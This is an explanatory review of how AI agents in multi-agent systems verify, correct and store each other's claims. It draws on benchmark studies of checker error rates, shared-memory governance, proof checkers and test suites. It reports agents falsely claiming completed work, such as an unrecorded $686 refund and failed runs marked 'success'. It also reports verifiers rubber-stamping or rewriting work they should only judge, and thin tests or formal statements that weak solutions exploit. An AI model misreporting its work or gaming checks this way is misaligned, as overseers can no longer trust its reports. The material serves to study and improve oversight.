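# How AI agents check and correct one another's claims, and decide which shared memories to trust

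## What is a verification loop, and what are its parts?

A verification loop is the cycle in which AI agents that work together make claims, check them, correct them, store them where other agents can read them, and later revise or withdraw them. Agents need this loop because, when several language models share a job, one agent builds on another's conclusion and usually cannot see how the other reached it. *PCM* (2026), a proposal for inter-agent messages that carry their own proof, describes how, once one agent accepts a false claim, every agent further down the line inherits it as a premise.

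### Agents, harnesses and shared memory

A language model on its own turns a context, which is all the text it is given, into an output. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result, and decides whether to continue, ask for information or stop. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single model call as the limiting case of an agent, one that may answer once and interact with nothing outside itself.

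The harness is the ordinary software that runs around the model. It determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system keeps its state, when checks run and when the work may end. Usage varies a little. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, count the harness as part of the agent, while Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, about the company's hosted service for long-running agents, uses the word for the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls. Distinguishing the model from the harness is useful because harness code can block an action outright, whereas a model can fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) includes a verifier among the parts of a harness. The verifier checks whether the agent accomplished the task, rather than relying on the model's report.

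A model's context is finite, and a new session starts without the old one's contents. Designers therefore give agents a memory, typically files or a database, from which the harness loads entries into later contexts. In a shared memory, several agents read from and write to the same store. In *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026) call a memory "heritable" once it is durable enough to reload, influential enough to shape behaviour, and portable enough to affect other agents or later sessions.

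Memory is different from a log. Anthropic's service keeps a "session", an append-only log of everything that happened in a run. Such a log might show that an agent opened a file and received some text, while a memory entry records what the agent concluded from that text. The entry can therefore be false even when the log is accurate.

### One claim, followed round the loop

Suppose a company uses three agents for purchasing. Agent A reads a supplier's contract and records in shared memory that it ends on 31 March, the date written in the contract. But the two companies have since signed an amendment, kept in a separate file, that extends the contract to 30 June. Agent B's job is to check A's record. Agent C plans purchases from the record and never opens the contract.

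A's entry is a claim, meaning a statement by an agent that others may rely on. Reports of finished work are also claims, though they are easy to mistake for facts. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) re-examines ten announcements by agents that they had fixed a fault in some code, to check whether the code had changed. Knowing who made a claim does not show that it is true. In an example from *PCM*, one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order. A digital signature can prove which agent sent the request, but that agent may have mistaken a failed tool call for a success.

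The next step is the check, which *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) breaks into four smaller steps: extract the claim, work out what would have to hold for it to be true, run procedures that test those conditions, and review the evidence. For A's entry, the result depends almost entirely on which conditions B sets in the second step. If B requires only that the contract say 31 March, B opens the contract, finds the date and passes the claim. If B also requires that no later document change the term, B looks for amendments, though B may be reading no more carefully than in the first case.

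B then accepts the claim, rejects it, or leaves it open. If B rejects it, the entry needs to be corrected. B might send it back to A with the reason or write the new date directly. Either way, "30 June" is a new claim and needs support just as "31 March" did, because B could have taken it from an unsigned draft of the amendment.

Admission is the decision whether a claim may enter shared memory. Checking a claim before storing it is cleaner, but many designs could let A write directly to the store and have B check the entry later, so C may read it first. MemGuard, described in *Persisting Verifier Signals for LLM-Agent Memory Governance* (2026), handles this gap by marking every entry as provisional, active, summarized or archived. By default, agents retrieve only active entries and summaries, so C would not see a provisional date.

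When C reads the entry, it may see only "contract ends 31 March", with nothing to show that A had looked at a single file. C stops ordering from this supplier after March and arranges more expensive stock elsewhere for the spring. The system now contains two errors, the date and the plan C based on it.

The loop closes when somebody discovers the amendment. The right way to handle the old entry depends on when it became false. The amendment already existed when A wrote the entry, so the entry was false from the start and should be retracted, which means withdrawing it and looking for anything that relied on it. If the companies had signed the amendment a week after A's reading, the entry would have been true when written, and supersession would fit better, marking the entry as replaced without deleting it.

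### False acceptance and false rejection

B can make two kinds of error, and the same ignorance can cause both. In the table, A sometimes finds the amendment and sometimes does not.

| | A's claim is right (30 June) | A's claim is wrong (31 March) |
|---|---|---|
| B accepts | Correct acceptance | False acceptance: B has read only the original contract |
| B refuses | False rejection: B has read only the original contract | Correct rejection: B has found the amendment |

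A verifier's false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong claims it accepts, and its false-rejection rate is the share of correct claims it rejects. The two rates have different denominators, so a single accuracy figure can hide a useless verifier. If one claim in ten is wrong, a verifier that accepts every claim is 90% accurate, with a false-rejection rate of zero and a false-acceptance rate of 100%.

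C, for its part, needs a different number: how many of the accepted entries are wrong. That depends on how reliable A was to begin with. Write *p* for the share of A's claims that are wrong, *a* for B's false-acceptance rate and *r* for B's false-rejection rate. The share of wrong claims among those that B accepts is then

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)).

Suppose A makes 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrong, and B has a false-acceptance rate of 20% and a false-rejection rate of 5%. B passes 20 wrong claims and 855 right ones, so about 2.3% of what C reads is false. B also rejects 125 claims, more than a third of which (45) are right. If half of A's claims are wrong instead, B, with the same error rates, passes 100 wrong claims and 475 right ones, and the false share rises to about 17%.

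Refusals are harder to count when a verifier can leave a claim unresolved. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* reports its verdict along with anything its checks could not resolve. This is more honest than forcing a yes or no, but anyone comparing it with a yes-or-no verifier has to decide whether "unresolved" counts as a refusal.

### Three powers that designs often merge

A system can easily give one agent the power to judge a claim, to change it and to decide which version other agents get from memory. The harm from combining these powers is clearest when the agent rejects a true claim. Say A has found the amendment and correctly recorded 30 June, while B has read only the original contract and rejects the entry. The effect of B's mistake depends on which powers B has. If B can only judge, the true entry stays in the store with B's objection attached, and another agent or a person can look at both.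 If B can also change claims, B rewrites A's entry to 31 March. If B's version also automatically becomes the one other agents get, C receives a false date that appears to have been checked, and the true date survives only in the log, if there is one.

A different problem arises when the same agent makes a claim and judges it. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* that an agent with direct access to its own memory store is both the only author and the only validator of what it knows. They attribute gradual distortion and vulnerability to planted entries to this arrangement. For agents that operate software through its screens, *Task-State Governance* (2026) never lets the agent doing the work certify that the work is complete. A separate verifier checks fresh screenshots without seeing the worker's reasoning or prompts. It must also find visible evidence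 that the worker made the change, because otherwise an agent could do nothing and claim credit for a state that already existed.

I think designs that include a checker too often neglect to isolate it from the agent it checks. If B works from A's summary of the contract, B has no independent information, even though it is a separate agent.

Authority over memory, meaning which entry prevails over another, needs its own rule. Cuadros and colleagues argue that access control and accurate retrieval don't settle who or what decides that a candidate memory becomes shared state. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one answer, "write authorization," which requires each entry to have an authenticated source and pass an explicit check before it enters long-term memory. Lam and colleagues propose a gate that rejects any update to the store that contradicts a set of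 protected core facts. Their proposal is conceptual, with no experiment to support it. Because the gate tests for consistency, it would reject the amendment in the purchasing example if the original end date were a protected fact.

A system can separate a verifier's judgment from the decision about an entry simply by storing them in different fields. A MemGuard record has one field for the verifier's label and another for the entry's state, so the system can keep the label without letting it determine what other agents see. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a system of language agents that divides the work among roles. A conflict-resolver identifies contradictory messages and the agents that wrote them, and those agents discuss the contradiction and write new messages themselves. Another agent, the decider, judges when the messages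 are sufficient for an answer.

Lam and colleagues concede that validating every update could make an agent too slow for live use, and Cuadros and colleagues raise a similar concern about human approval, which scales badly. For a note about office stationery, one agent with all three powers may be adequate. Separating those powers matters more when more agents will act on an entry without checking it.

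### Names and ancestry

The word "witness" has no settled meaning in this literature, though some designs use it for the checking agent. In *Task-State Governance*, a separate verifier does the "independent witnessing". In *EIO-Agents* (2026), a witness is a piece of evidence. A rule determines which kinds of record can prove what an agent did, and a tool's result counts only if the claim also cites the call that produced it. In Gas Town, Steve Yegge's system for running many coding agents at once, Witnesses are agents that nudge stuck workers (*Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town*). Most authors write "verifier", "critic" or "judge", and "verifier" is the safest of these for an agent or program, separate from the claimant, that judges a claim.

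The verification loop descends from fault-tolerant computing, truth maintenance, and blackboard systems. Fault-tolerant computing supplied the idea of checking a component's output while the system runs. *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978) addressed errors left over from faulty design as well as occasional hardware malfunctions. Avižienis distinguishes two basic forms. A recovery block applies an acceptance test to one program's output and switches to an alternate program if the test fails, while N-version software runs several independently written programs and looks for agreement among their outputs. Today's single verifiers descend from the first form and voting panels from the second. Truth maintenance, which *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) traces to a 1978 master's thesis by Jon Doyle, gave an independent module the job of maintaining a problem solver's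 beliefs. Shared memory comes from blackboard systems, whose early history *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) recounts. In one of them, Hearsay-II, specialist programs posted partial hypotheses on a common board, and a scheduler chose which specialist to run next. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) cautions that a modern shared store is comparable to a blackboard only if agents' contributions change a common picture of the problem and that picture determines which agent works next. The purchasing agents' store would not qualify, because C only consults it.

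### Faulty verification as a recognised failure

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) provides evidence that real systems fail at this step. Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) built it by studying traces, which are records of multi-agent systems at work. The current version draws on 1,642 traces from seven frameworks and sorts failures into 14 modes under three headings: specification, misalignment between agents, and task verification.

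The verification category has three failure modes. Premature termination, where a run stops before it has met its goal, makes up 6.2% of the failures, missing or incomplete verification 8.2%, and incorrect verification 9.1%, which together is nearly a quarter. In the purchasing example, A would terminate prematurely if it closed the file before looking for amendments, C would lack verification if B never ran, and B's approval of 31 March would be incorrect verification. Cemri and colleagues found that many verifiers made only superficial checks, and that adding a check against the task's high-level goal brought a gain of 15.6%.

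These percentages are shares of observed failures, so they do not show how often any verifier passes wrong claims. The models that produced the traces date from 2024 and early 2025, and the proportions may well have changed since. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) also points out that the agents in these systems shared a coordinator and a workspace, and that some MAST modes, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise among agents that each keep their own context.

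A MAST label also doesn't show what the verifier should have checked. Wang and colleagues applied the labels to 95 failed runs and traced each failure to its origin. "Incorrect verification" fitted 44 runs, whose failures began in five ways: 16 with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, six with a garbled handoff between agents, four with a misread observation and two with a defective brief. The verifier would have had to check where the fact came from to catch a fabrication, and whether it was checking the right task to catch a garbled handoff.

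In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. A language model annotated the runs, and no one checked its annotations against human judgment, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain. The pattern still matches the purchasing example, where the amendment was on file the whole time.

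## How well does a second agent catch the first one's errors?

A second agent catches some of the first one's errors but misses many. In the two studies that measured this most directly, verifiers accepted about a third to three quarters of the wrong work, depending on the model. Whether the check improves the final result also depends on what the system does after a rejection.

### What an agent's own report is worth

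When an agent reports that it has finished a task, it relies on its own context, including anything it misread along the way, such as a failed tool call. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term "false success" for the resulting error, in which the agent says it has completed the task but the state of the environment shows otherwise. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that $686 has been refunded to their card, but the database has no record of the refund.

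Advani looked for false success in public runs of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program scores each run by comparing the final state of the environment with the correct one, so the agent's messages can't affect the score. Of 9,876 runs from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted these failures by searching each closing message for phrases that assert a completed action or admit a failure. The search classified 616 as false successes, 753 as honest failures and 361 as unclear. Human labels agreed with the search on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

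False successes made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks, 47% in retail and 3% in telecoms. They made up about 6% of all runs, because most runs succeeded. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The telecoms figure may be low because the simulated customer there can check the state independently. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, since it rests on one domain with 15 false successes.

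A second benchmark, AppWorld, does not need the phrase search because its coding agents, which handle email, payments and shopping, record "success" or "fail" in a database field when they stop. Of 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agents had marked 1,425 (75.8%) as "success". This figure describes a selected group, because Advani left out two agent designs that always wrote "success" on completion and 3,120 runs with no recorded status. The models are from GPT-4o's generation.

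Advani tested whether models could detect another agent's false successes by reading the record of the run. The test used five models as judges, with five different prompts, on 295 of the τ²-bench runs. The measure was AUROC, here the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and no combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agents had not seen, did not help.

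The judges were responding to confident wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs with assertive language 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of what had actually happened. They therefore rated agents that admitted failure lower than agents that wrongly reported success.

A simple classifier trained on word counts did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and its AUROC fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. It had learned the wording typical of false successes in one setting and, like the judges, did not check the database.

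### Asking the same model to look again

The simplest way to check a model's answer is to ask the same model to review it. Huang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that, without outside feedback, models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems. Later results are more mixed. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five newer models answer questions and then revise their answers, without tools or hints about which answers were wrong.

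The gains were largest on satisfiability problems, where the task is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. A second pass removed about 66% of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the gains were smaller and the revisions much less reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11% correct to 13.5%. It corrected wrong answers on 11% of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 8.5%, which was more than three quarters of the answers it had originally got right. If another agent has already acted on the first answer, that many reversals are harmful even though the average has improved.

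A different model usually checks an answer better than the model that wrote it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of questions, using many of them both to solve problems and to check solutions. It measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share that were right before checking. Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking answers by other models in the same family, and most from checking other families' answers. Better solvers were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or their own family.

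Lu and colleagues suspect that recent reasoning models gain little from a separate self-check because they already check while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3 outputs and 73% of DeepSeek outputs, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. These findings all come from self-contained questions, but an agent's claim that it has repaired a program or cancelled an order depends on files and records that a verifier may never open.

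### TeamBench: a verifier with its own permissions

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, tested verifiers on longer work, mostly software and data tasks. Many multi-agent systems assign roles only through prompts, so an agent told to verify may start doing the work itself. TeamBench enforces the roles through operating-system permissions, with each agent in its own container:

- The planner reads the full requirements but cannot edit files or run commands.
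- The executor edits files and runs commands but sees only a short brief, plus whatever the planner sends.
- The verifier reads the requirements, the finished files and the executor's logs, and then issues a verdict. It cannot change the files or run tests.

A fixed script then grades the work. Kim and colleagues put three small commercial models into the three roles in all 27 combinations and ran each combination three times on each of 25 tasks. Of the 2,025 runs, 1,083 produced a usable verdict. In 778 of these, the work failed the script's check, but the verifiers had approved 384 of the 778, a false-acceptance rate of 49.4%. They had rejected only 20 of the 305 submissions that passed, a false-rejection rate of 6.6%.

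The pooled figure averages over large differences between models. GPT-5.4 Mini approved 36% of failing work, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 60%, and Gemini-3 Flash approved 77%. Gemini-3 Flash was also the most likely to reject good work, at 19%, so leniency alone does not explain its errors.

The false-acceptance rate drops to 22.3% (384 approvals out of 1,720) if the 942 runs without a verdict count as refusals. This calculation treats all 942 as failing submissions that the verifier correctly refused, even though it produced nothing usable. The 22.3% figure is more relevant for a harness that blocks work until it has a valid approval, but such a harness would also stall on nearly half of its runs. The grading script may also be wrong in places. On the tasks that passed an audit of the graders, the false-acceptance rate was 38.7%.

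Kim and colleagues read the 384 false acceptances and describe three recurring patterns. In the first, the verifier approves without looking at the executor's evidence, which Haiku 4.5 did most often. In the second, it echoes the executor's claim of completion without comparing the work with the requirements, which was most common in Gemini-3 Flash. In the third, it tries to edit the code instead of judging it. A harness can detect the first pattern by recording which files the verifier opened. Echoing is harder to detect, because a verifier can open every file and still take its conclusion from the executor's message.

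In a separate comparison, permissions kept verifiers from rewriting the work they were checking, but did not make them any better at checking it. Verifiers tried to edit code 256 times when only a prompt defined their role, and 72 times when the system enforced it. Teams completed about the same share of tasks either way, 42.7% with prompts alone and 40.5% with enforcement.

Teams could do better without a verifier. On 155 tasks, removing it raised the mean partial score (the share of the script's checks that the work satisfied) by 5.5 points. The harm comes from the verifier's interventions, since one that approved everything could not lower the score. In one task, based on a real bug in the Django web framework, the verifier asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the executor broke a working test while adding it. The team scored 0.25 with the verifier and 0.33 without it.

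This result is only weak evidence against verifiers in general, because Gemini-3 Flash filled every role in that experiment, and it was the worst of the three verifiers. On a separate set of 90 tasks, teams built from Claude Opus 4.7 completed 37.8% with a verifier and 33.3% without, a difference of four tasks. Gemini-3 Flash teams completed 25.6% with a verifier and 27.8% without, a difference of two tasks. The verifier clearly helped in some cases. On a build that combined several programming languages, it rejected two attempts that broke the build, and the team then achieved a perfect score, compared with 0.45 for a single agent with full access.

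People in the same role were also lenient. Kim and colleagues had 11 teams of three people work under these role restrictions, and all 11 submitted their work as complete. When the script regraded the submissions, they passed 60% of the checks on average. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that some of the leniency comes from the role itself, in which the verifier gets one pass over the work and cannot run anything.

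### A verifier that can only withhold

In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested a much simpler verifier on the retail tasks of τ²-bench. After an agent stopped, the harness showed the same underlying model at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and asked whether the task was complete. The verifier had no access to the database and cost less than one cent per episode.

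The verifier rejected 83 of the 137 episodes that had ended in the wrong state (61%) and 16 of the 92 correct episodes (17%). Zhang and colleagues call an episode a false pass when the agent stops as if finished and the verifier accepts a wrong result. The verifier's rejections reduced false passes from 57.2% to 21.0% of all episodes.

Agents succeeded at about the same rate with a verifier (40.2% of episodes) as without one (37.9%). The difference reflects two separate sets of runs. The verifier could not have caused it, because the benchmark scores each episode before the verifier sees it, and a rejection does not send the agent back to work. A rejection only stops the system from treating the result as finished. If the agent has already refunded the wrong order, the refund stands until someone reverses it.

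A check can be useful in one study and harmful in the other because a rejection has different effects in each. In TeamBench, a rejection sends the executor back to work, where it may repair bad work or spoil good work, while a rejection in the retail study does neither. Even when the objection is right, sending work back doesn't guarantee a repair. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models given high-quality feedback over several rounds still levelled off below the performance they could have reached.

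It is surprising that a verifier with so little information did this well when Advani's judges did so badly on the same benchmark. Most likely, they were checking for different errors. Advani asked judges to separate real successes from failures in which the agent confidently claimed success. Zhang and colleagues counted an agent as claiming completion whenever the conversation ended normally, so their wrong episodes can include ones where the agent openly said it could not help. Those are easy to reject from the last few messages. If this explains the difference, 61% overstates how well the verifier would catch a confident false claim.

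The result also looks weaker outside retail. In a small airline trial, the verifier again rejected 61% of wrong episodes (25 of 41), but it rejected 41% of correct ones too (7 of 17).

Whether such a check is worthwhile depends on the cost of a false pass. Zhang and colleagues compared the verifier with giving agents a prewritten plan for each task, which raised their success rate. On tasks that change customer records, the plan was worth slightly more than the verifier when each false pass cost $2. At $200, the verifier was worth about $97 per episode and the plan about $35. The comparison leaves out the cost of holding up correct work. Including it would favour the plan.

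### How many accepted claims are still wrong?

When agents are often wrong, a verifier with error rates like these still accepts many wrong claims. Suppose agents make 1,000 claims and 300 are wrong. A verifier with a false-acceptance rate of 49% accepts 147 of the wrong claims. If its false-rejection rate is 19%, it accepts 567 of the 700 correct claims and rejects the other 133. The next agent then reads 714 accepted claims, of which about 21% are wrong, compared with 30% before the check.

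These inputs are somewhat pessimistic because they combine TeamBench's pooled false-acceptance rate with the false-rejection rate of its worst verifier. For the same 1,000 claims, the table uses false-acceptance and false-rejection rates that were measured together.

| Verifier | False acceptance | False rejection | Wrong claims accepted | Right claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are wrong |
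|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 49% | 19% | 147 | 567 | 21% |
| Kim and colleagues, all verifiers | 49.4% | 6.6% | 148 | 654 | 18% |
| Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Mini | 36.3% | 3.3% | 109 | 677 | 14% |
| Kim and colleagues, Gemini-3 Flash | 77.0% | 18.6% | 231 | 570 | 29% |
| Zhang and colleagues, retail | 39% | 17% | 118 | 578 | 17% |

Gemini-3 Flash is barely better than no verifier. The pooled TeamBench verifiers and the retail verifier perform almost equally well, despite the gap between 49% and 39%, because the retail verifier catches more wrong claims partly by rejecting more claims overall, both right and wrong.

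A quick way to compare verifiers is to work with odds. With *a* and *r* again standing for the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates,

odds that an accepted claim is wrong = odds before the check × *a* / (1 − *r*).

In the worked example the multiplier is 0.49 / 0.81, or about 0.6. A verifier whose multiplier is 1 provides no information, however many claims it rejects.

When a verifier rejects a claim, many harnesses have the agent try again until the verifier accepts. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives that, if every attempt has the same chance of being wrong, the loop's final result is wrong as often as any accepted claim. Here that is 21% of the time, after an average of 1.4 attempts. Retrying produces an answer for every task but does not make the accepted answers more reliable.

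Checking each claim twice could reduce the share of wrong claims to about 14% if the two checks erred independently. But the same paper shows that the gain can shrink when some candidates are easier to accept than others. In the extreme case, a verifier that always accepts the same 49% of wrong claims will accept them all again on the second check.

When errors are rare, false rejection becomes the bigger problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) examines verifiers that look for invented references in academic papers, assuming that about 2% of references are invented. Even for the most precise models, only one in every six to ten flagged references was invented, and for the least precise, one in every 35 to 39. Some of these false alarms came from the software around the model rather than the model itself. One common design searches several databases and flags a reference if any of them has no match, so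 an outage in a single database can make a real reference look invented. This design caught 97–99% of invented references but wrongly flagged 43–48% of real ones, while a more conservative set of rules caught 82% and wrongly flagged 5%.

### Teams with and without a checking orchestrator

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same lead author as TeamBench, tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure, with similar computing budgets. In an "independent" team, several agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a "centralized" team, an agent called the orchestrator divides up the task, directs the other agents and cross-checks their outputs.

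Single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks on average, independent teams on 37.0%, and teams with an orchestrator on 46.3%. Teams with an orchestrator therefore did about as well as a single agent, but took almost four times as many turns. Their improvement over independent teams can't all be counted as evidence for checking, because the orchestrator also planned and distributed the work.

Results varied widely by task, which the averages don't show. On financial analysis, where agents can study separate documents in parallel, teams with an orchestrator scored 63.1% and a single agent scored 34.9%. On a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the one before, the teams scored 28.2% and a single agent scored 56.8%. The teams used their budget to split up a job that one agent could finish in three moves.

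Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that teams fail at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's rate, according to their task-level error measure. The average success rates above give a ratio of 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for teams with an orchestrator. People often quote the study as showing that teams multiply errors by between 4 and 17, which misreads one of its two error measures.

The larger numbers come from the trace-level measure, an estimate of how much extra work agents do because of coordination failures. It is 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. It cannot be a multiplier on wrong answers, because multiplying the single-agent failure rate of 53% by either number gives more than 100%. The paper makes this easy to misread by describing the 17.2 as mistakes that cascade to the final output. In the paper's statistical model, the trace-level measure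 had no significant effect on success by itself after accounting for a team's other features. But the better single agents already did on a task, the more strongly a high value was associated with lower success.

### What the verifier can open

Most of the verifiers described so far worked from messages, logs or files they could read but not run. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier with more access, called Gandalf. It starts after the agent has finished and works in the same environment on a temporary copy of the files. It can open a spreadsheet in its original format, follow the formulas and run code, but it cannot alter the work it is judging. It also receives written guidance on the conventions of the field, such as when accountants show a figure as negative.

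Dücker and colleagues tested Gandalf on 24 investment-banking tasks with 2,464 criteria. Two bankers judged every criterion independently, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. The score was F1 on unmet criteria, which combines the share of unmet criteria that a verifier finds with the share of its "unmet" verdicts that are right. A perfect verifier scores 1, and one that approves everything scores 0. Gandalf scored 0.864 using Gemini 3 Flash, the model that did worst as a verifier in TeamBench.

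The added access explains only part of that score. The strongest rival, which reads text extracted from the files and never opens them, scored 0.852 at five times the cost. Much of the improvement over TeamBench may come from the questions. Checking whether a particular total matches its inputs is a narrower job than approving a whole project, and experts had already written down what the verifier should look for.

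On a second set of tasks, which used personal-productivity software, Gandalf again came first, scoring 0.955 against 0.934 for the best alternative. The rival that came close on the banking tasks fell behind on these. Another rival, which reads only the record of the agent's actions, did well on these but poorly on the banking tasks. The record can be enough when the work consists of actions such as sending an email, but an error in a financial model may lie in a formula that the record doesn't show.

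## When can a check rest on evidence outside the agents?

A check can rest on evidence outside the agents when the claim can be turned into a question that can be answered by running a program or consulting a record or document, and when the agent that made the claim cannot alter the answer. These checks rely on a model's judgement to different degrees. A proof checker requires none once the question is fixed, a test suite or database query requires little, and a verifier that reads screenshots or looks up sources requires a good deal. Each check settles only the question posed, which is often narrower than the claim.

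### Proof checkers

People and models write mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains that a proof that passes does prove the theorem as written in Lean. The kernel cannot check whether the Lean version matches the theorem its author had in mind.

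*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the textbook theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (such as the numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends) attains its maximum. This means there is a point *x* in the set where the function is at least as large as at every other point *y*. Suppose a model translating this into Lean reverses the order of "there is an *x*" and "for every *y*". The formal version now means that for every *y* there is some *x* where the function is at least as large, which is trivially true because *x* can be *y* itself. The kernel would correctly accept a one-line proof, and other agents could then cite the result as if it were the real theorem.

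A different mistake, leaving out the condition that the set is not empty, makes the formal version false, because an empty set has no point at which to attain a maximum. No proof of the formal version can exist, so a model would fail to prove it even though the original theorem is true.

Mismatches like these can go unnoticed until a model exploits them. Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, solved the Lean version of Problem 124 in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than the question Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

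Ammanamanchi and colleagues also ran automatic checks on five collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems counting each released version separately. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. A machine-checkable certificate confirmed the defect in 398 cases, though half of those came from one collection that used axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Many of the other warnings concern arithmetic. For natural numbers, Lean evaluates both 2 − 3 and 2 / 0 as 0, so a formula copied exactly from a textbook can change meaning.

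Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an AI assistant helped write the Lean code and the human authors reviewed the statements, which is a much smaller job than reviewing the proofs. Models are useful here mainly as a first screen. GPT-5.2 checked 92 problems and found 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its warnings were right.

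### Software tests

A passing test suite shows that the program gave the expected results on the tested inputs. It doesn't show how the program handles other inputs or whether the expected results were correct.

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models repair real bugs in open-source software and a repair counts if it passes the project's tests. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a case from the Django web framework. A complete repair had to change both `escape()`, a function that makes text safe to show on a web page, and `urlize()`, which handles web addresses in such text. The developers' tests checked only the output of `escape()`, so a patch that left `urlize()` unchanged passed.

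Thin tests like these are common. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditor tried to write new tests that an accepted patch would fail and the developers' patch would pass. It succeeded for 26.8% of the patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of the benchmark that people had screened for quality. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests by writing plausible but wrong patches and then adding tests to catch them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), these stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reviews two earlier studies that found lower rates of 7.8% and 12.75%. Those studies covered different agents and probably searched less thoroughly for faults.

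Stricter tests can also reject correct solutions. Before counting rejections, the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 whose new tests required details specific to the developers' patch. The team revised or removed those tests, but any test written with one solution in mind may favour solutions that resemble it.

Tests that miss faults also distort measurements of verifiers. In a small pilot reported in *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026), three Claude models reviewed reference solutions to Python exercises and decided by majority vote. They flagged 5% of the solutions from one collection as faulty and 42% from another. Some of the extra flags were correct, because the solutions contained faults that the official tests never triggered, but anyone relying on those tests would count these flags as false rejections. The pilot can't show how much of the gap comes from inadequate tests, because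 the prompts may also have suited one collection better and only one person judged the flags.

A proof can cover the inputs that tests miss. *SWE-Proof* also checks patches against a formal specification, so a program can prove that no input makes the patch violate it. Even with structured specifications in ordinary language, 17.8 percentage points of the pass rate still came from patches that the auditor could distinguish from the developers' own. But a formal specification can omit something its author meant, which is the same problem that arises in mathematics.

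### Database state

An agent in Advani's study wrongly reported a $686 airline refund. A database query would have found no record of it. If the query had found one, that would have shown only that the record existed when the query ran, not whether the customer was entitled to the money, whether the agent had also changed records that the query did not read, or whether the bank ever paid.

Comparing the whole database before and after a run can expose stray changes, but it is harder to know the correct values in advance. τ²-bench can score a run by its final state because its designers supplied the right final state for every task. In live work, someone has to derive that state from the customer's request. If a model does this and misreads the request in the same way as the agent, the wrong record will pass the check.

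### Screenshots

Agents that operate websites often cannot access the site's database, so a verifier has to rely on what the screen showed. A screenshot records only what a page displayed at one moment, so it misses anything the agent never displayed and any later changes. A model also still has to interpret the screenshot.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a system called the Universal Verifier, which compares an agent's claims with its screenshots in five main steps:

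1. A model writes success criteria from the task alone. It does not see the agent's run, because a model that does tends to write criteria that fit whatever the agent did.
2. A model scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, and the system keeps the most relevant few for each one.
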